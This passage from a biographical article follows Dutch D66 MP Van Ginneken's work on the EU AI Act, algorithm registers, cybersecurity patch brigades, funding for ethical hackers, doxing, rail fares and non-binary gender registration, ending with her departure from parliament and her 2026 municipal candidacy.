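The draft also banned AI that exploits the weaknesses of vulnerable people. At first the ban covered only children and people with disabilities, and D66 had asked the cabinet to go further. By November the text also included people in a weak social or economic position. Van Ginneken asked whether it covered women, LGBTI people and people with a migration background, since AI systems harm them disproportionately often. Blok agreed that the ban should be broader and said the cabinet was working towards this, but he could not guarantee the result. The final act protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. It does not name any of the groups she listed, though their members may be protected on one of those other grounds.

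She also wanted a national algorithm register. Amsterdam, Utrecht and The Hague were each building their own, and she feared they were duplicating each other's work. The House had already adopted a motion in January 2021 for a central government register. Blok thought a register of every algorithm would be unworkable, because even a simple mortgage calculator is an algorithm. He left the matter to the interior ministry.

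The Netherlands now has a national algorithm register, but filling it has been slow. When the Tweede Kamer voted in 2023 to make registration compulsory for new high-risk algorithms in central government, Computable found only a small number of algorithms in the existing registers. In February 2025 a motion by Jesse Six Dijkstra (NSC) asked every ministry for a plan to register other algorithms with a serious impact, including those that select people for checks. The Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* contains the motion, which was adopted with only the Christian Democrats against. Ten months later Van Marum wrote that his ministry "encourages" bodies to publish their human rights assessments in the register. The AI Act will add an EU database in which public bodies must register the high-risk systems they use, but the public will not be able to see the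 entries on policing and migration.

Van Ginneken's last question was who would supervise the act. Blok said he needed the final text before he could choose, and named the data protection authority, the telecom agency and the food safety authority as possibilities. He expected supervision to require more staff.

The government has since chosen ten supervisors, each for its own field, as the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026) describes. The data protection authority gets much of the work, including supervision of the banned uses and many of the high-risk systems. It will coordinate the others together with the inspectorate for digital infrastructure, the successor to the telecom agency. The division draws on each supervisor's knowledge of its field, but members from several parties feared that the ten would interpret the act differently. The Dutch law that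 gives the supervisors their powers will probably be late, and in 2026 the government was still working out the cost. Van Ginneken had warned five years earlier that the data protection authority could not cope with its existing tasks, and members also asked whether it could handle the new ones.

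## Digital policy, rail, gender registration and departure, 2022–2026

From 2022, D66 had two members working on digital policy. Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz handled debates on AI and debates held before meetings of the EU's Telecom Council, while Van Ginneken concentrated on cybersecurity. On 25 January 2023, Dekker-Abdulaziz chaired the Digital Affairs committee's debate on AI and also spoke for D66. The Tweede Kamer does not list Van Ginneken among the four members present. She had questioned Stef Blok on the AI Act fourteen months earlier, but she no longer spoke for D66 on AI by the time ChatGPT made it a popular subject.

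Tweede Kamer (2022) lists Van Ginneken as the only D66 member at a consultation on a cybersecurity bill. The bill allowed the government to pass warnings about digital threats to companies outside "vital" sectors such as energy and telecoms, and to organisations that warn others.

### Patch brigades

Van Ginneken thought warnings about software flaws were not enough. When someone finds a flaw in software, the maker usually publishes an update, or patch, to fix it. Criminals can use the patch to locate the flaw, and they scan the internet for companies that have not installed it. In *Motie van het lid Van Ginneken* (2022), submitted on 20 April, she wanted the justice minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, to get trade associations and similar bodies to help their members. She called the teams that would do this "patch brigades".

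Queeny Rajkowski of the VVD asked what was new about this, apart from the brigade itself, since two government centres already informed companies about flaws. Van Ginneken replied that companies had to close the gaps themselves, and that many gave this a low priority or hesitated because they did not know how a patch would affect the rest of their systems (Tweede Kamer, *Online veiligheid en cybersecurity*, 2022). Her answer reflects her experience in IT. A small company that depends on one old program may have good reason to fear an update, and another warning will not help it.

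Yeşilgöz took over the motion, meaning the government accepted it without a vote. In November Van Ginneken asked how many brigades had gone out and how many companies they had protected. Yeşilgöz gave no numbers but said the idea was now part of the action plan for the national cybersecurity strategy and that she would talk to trade associations about it.

### A digital budget without amounts

That exchange took place on 14 November 2022, when the House discussed the digital parts of several ministries' budgets together for the first time. Yeşilgöz attended for the cabinet with Micky Adriaansens, the economic affairs minister, and Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalisation. D66 was the only party to send two speakers, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2022). Van Ginneken spoke on the budget, cybersecurity, the trade register and doxing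 (publishing someone's personal details to intimidate them). Dekker-Abdulaziz spoke on algorithms, the government's data collection and the large technology companies.

Van Ginneken began with the budget. She and Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party had earlier put forward a motion for a single overview of government spending on digital matters. The cabinet had sent a bundle of ministries' plans that gave no amounts and left out the wider budgets for implementing agencies, regulators and support programmes. Two days after the televised arrival of Sinterklaas, who in Dutch tradition brings good children sweets and bad ones a rod, she said the House had been given the rod. She asked what had gone wrong and whether next year's budget would be complete.

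Van Huffelen pointed to a public dashboard showing the costs of large IT projects and of maintenance. From January 2023, new policy proposals would also include a section on their digital consequences and costs. But she did not expect to finish her plan for the remaining spending until sometime during 2023, too late for a complete overview in the 2024 budget. On that timetable, the House would not receive what Van Ginneken had asked for until after she had left parliament.

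Without the amounts, members could not compare what the government spent on new systems with what it spent on supervising them. Leijten said that two of the supervising bodies, the data protection authority and the agency for identity data, were underfunded, and pointed to the agency's debt of €30.1 million at the end of 2021. Van Huffelen denied that the agency was short of money, saying that a reserve covered the deficit. Danai van Weerdenburg of the PVV concluded that this had not been a budget debate, because there was no complete budget.

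The debate also showed that the old fragmentation remained. Dekker-Abdulaziz asked whether government bodies such as the land registry should sell data that traders use to build profiles of people. Van Huffelen left the question to a colleague. Adriaansens answered only Van Ginneken's related question about the trade register, and when Dekker-Abdulaziz pressed her, she said the ministers would first have to coordinate.

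Dekker-Abdulaziz had more success when she raised a trial in 80 municipalities that asked residents for photographs of their furniture and toilets to help value their homes for tax. Van Huffelen found this very worrying and said she would tell the municipalities to stop. She also promised Leijten and Kauthar Bouchallikh that she would make the human rights assessment compulsory for government algorithms, which Van Ginneken had suggested in 2021 for high-risk systems.

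### Small companies and ethical hackers

Van Ginneken argued that more prevention was needed because companies depend on each other. She said that only half of companies with more than ten employees regularly analysed their digital risks, and that a quarter of small businesses did nothing about digital security. She had recently visited ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of machines for making computer chips. ASML works with hundreds of smaller companies and has to share sensitive technical specifications with them, so a thief can target the weakest supplier instead of ASML.

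Van Ginneken was pleased that the new strategy ended what she called the artificial division between vital and other companies, but a single national cybersecurity centre was still years away. She also asked why the government wanted only 50 regional and sectoral partnerships by the end of 2023 when it already had 48. Yeşilgöz replied that the priority was to keep the existing ones going and that she expected six more from the current subsidy scheme.

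Van Ginneken also asked about a new coordination centre for cybersecurity research. She thought an existing partnership, dcypher, could do this work with less overhead. Adriaansens replied that the centre would distribute European research money, and that combining it with dcypher, which brought together public and private organisations, could lead to conflicts of interest.

Van Ginneken's main proposal was to give groups of ethical hackers public funding for several years at a time. Ethical hackers look for flaws in other organisations' systems and warn the owners. Dutch groups such as DIVD and the Internet Cleanup Foundation did this with volunteers, and she wanted to prevent their knowledge from disappearing when a few people left. Yeşilgöz valued their work but did not want a separate scheme. She preferred to include the groups in a broader plan to help organisations that pass on security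 information find their own lasting funding.

By then the debate was short of time, and the two D66 members had one minute each for their second turn. Van Ginneken called the minister's answers on prevention mediocre and said she would have liked to discuss them further. She submitted her motion for a subsidy scheme in 2023, to be paid for with unallocated money in the justice budget.

She revised the text twice before the House voted on 29 November. The final version, *Nader gewijzigde motie van het lid Van Ginneken c.s.* (2022), mentions that relying on volunteers puts continuity at risk. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Begrotingsonderdelen die zien op digitalisering* (2022) shows that Rajkowski had added her signature to those of Volt and the Labour Party, so the motion had support from the largest governing party as well as the opposition. A drawback of subsidies is that these groups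 also look for flaws in government systems, and would come to depend on an organisation they may have to embarrass.

Van Ginneken in turn signed three of Rajkowski's motions, on deepfakes, a quality mark for companies that supply IT to small businesses, and cybersecurity exercises for companies outside the vital sectors. In its written reply, the government left the motion on exercises to the judgement of the Tweede Kamer, on the understanding that its own centre would only advise and encourage. It said that the market already offered such exercises and that a new quality mark would have to fit in with European rules.

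### Home addresses

The Chamber of Commerce's trade register contains the business addresses of self-employed people, many of whom work from home. In April 2022 D66 proposed a motion to hide some of these addresses. Van Ginneken later asked about the register's business model, because the Chamber earned money by supplying this information. She said that personal data were not merchandise and that the government least of all should be "a dealer".

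Adriaansens confirmed that hiding addresses would go ahead in 2023 and that there was money for it. Changing how the Chamber earned its income would take until at least 2024, because something had to replace the fees. Van Ginneken said she was half happy with this.

She was also concerned about the bill to make doxing a crime. Public prosecutors expected 1,500 new cases a year, but the cabinet had not set aside extra money for the police or the prosecution service. She warned that without it the protection would be "an empty shell". Yeşilgöz expected the law to add little work because most victims would report doxing together with another offence, such as a threat. That was plausible, but prosecutors evidently expected otherwise. Yeşilgöz promised to review the funding if problems appeared, and Van Ginneken accepted this and dropped her planned motion. Doxing became a crime on 1 January 2024.

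### Rail

Van Ginneken's portfolio had grown to include roads, railways and public transport. In autumn 2022 she proposed motions on other operators' access to the main rail routes, the double boarding fare, fare integration and bicycle parking at stations.

State-owned NS runs most trains on the main network, and regional companies run many of the smaller lines. The cabinet was preparing to give NS a new contract from 2025 without inviting competing bids. More competition could bring passengers extra trains or lower prices. The usual objection is that newcomers will choose the busiest routes, leaving NS with less income to pay for quiet ones.

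The double boarding fare arises because several companies run public transport. A Dutch fare normally consists of a fixed amount plus a price per kilometre, and a passenger who changes from a train to a bus can pay the fixed amount twice. If the fixed amount were €1 and each kilometre cost 20 cents, a direct journey of ten kilometres would cost €3, and the same distance with a change would cost €4. Fare integration goes further than removing the second fixed amount. It sets one price for the whole trip, whichever companies carry the passenger. The companies then have to agree on how to divide the money, and they or the government must make up for any income they lose.

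### An "X" in official documents

Van Ginneken's most ambitious attempt to change the law concerned gender registration, which she had kept in her portfolio. The gender in a Dutch passport comes from the municipal population register, which follows the birth certificate. Since 2014, people aged 16 or over have been able to have the certificate changed from male to female or the reverse without going to court, if they have a statement from an expert. This procedure offers no third option, so non-binary people, who do not identify as either a man or a woman, have to ask a judge if they want an "X" in their passport. A court ruling first made this possible in 2018.

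A government bill to simplify the existing procedure was already before the House. In late 2021 Van Ginneken proposed an amendment to it that would let non-binary people obtain an X without a judge. This was the quick route because the change would have become law with the rest of the bill. The Council of State, which advises the government and parliament on legislation, advised against the amendment on legal grounds.

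In June 2022 she proposed her own bill instead. A separate bill needs its own explanation and advice, and both houses of parliament must pass it. Her bill had not become law when she left the House eighteen months later, and non-binary people still had to go to court.

The population register already had a third code, for people whose sex is unknown, and passports show this as an X. The legal side is harder than the technical side because other laws also distinguish between men and women, for instance in deciding who a child's legal parents are. Supporters of the X can answer that judges were already granting it, so these questions existed anyway, and that only people with the time and money for a court case could get one.

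Van Ginneken also defended the government's bill, which would abolish the expert's statement. She said the requirement gave the impression that transgender people could not make this decision for themselves. Some opponents feared that men would change their registered gender to get into women's changing rooms. She replied that nobody checks passports at the door. That is a good answer for changing rooms, but it does not settle what institutions that check official records, such as prisons, should do.

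### Online abuse

The abuse that Utrecht Data School had measured during the 2021 campaign continued after Van Ginneken entered parliament. In November 2022 she announced that she was leaving Twitter after receiving hate speech there. Leaving also put her at a professional disadvantage, because politicians used Twitter to reach journalists and voters.

The same problem had come up in that month's budget debate. Van Weerdenburg argued that social media work as a safety valve because people can vent by swearing at politicians online. Henri Bontenbal, a Christian Democrat, called this naive because hateful language could lead to threats, and some ministers already needed protection. Van Ginneken had asked to interrupt but gave up her turn.

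Yeşilgöz said the police team for threatened politicians sometimes waited a long time for a social media company to respond about a threatening message, which delayed the search for the sender. She also announced a government-funded hotline for people harmed by unlawful material, including doxing. Its staff would check each report against privacy law or the platform's own terms. Such measures can help with threats and published addresses, but they do much less about a large number of insults that are each legal. Leaving the platform may be the only remedy for those.

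### The elections of 2023 and 2026

Rutte's fourth cabinet fell in July 2023 over asylum policy, and the Netherlands voted again on 22 November. D66 put Van Ginneken 12th on its list, up from 22nd in 2021. She received 11,122 votes, 153 more than in 2021, but was again well short of the threshold for winning a seat on personal votes. The party fell from 24 seats to nine, too few for her to win one from 12th place. She left the House on 5 December 2023, after two years and eight months.

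In March 2026 she stood for election again, for the city council of Amsterdam, where she lives. She was 38th on the D66 list, a place normally held by candidates who support the campaign without expecting to win a seat, and received 98 votes. D66 won eight of the 45 seats.
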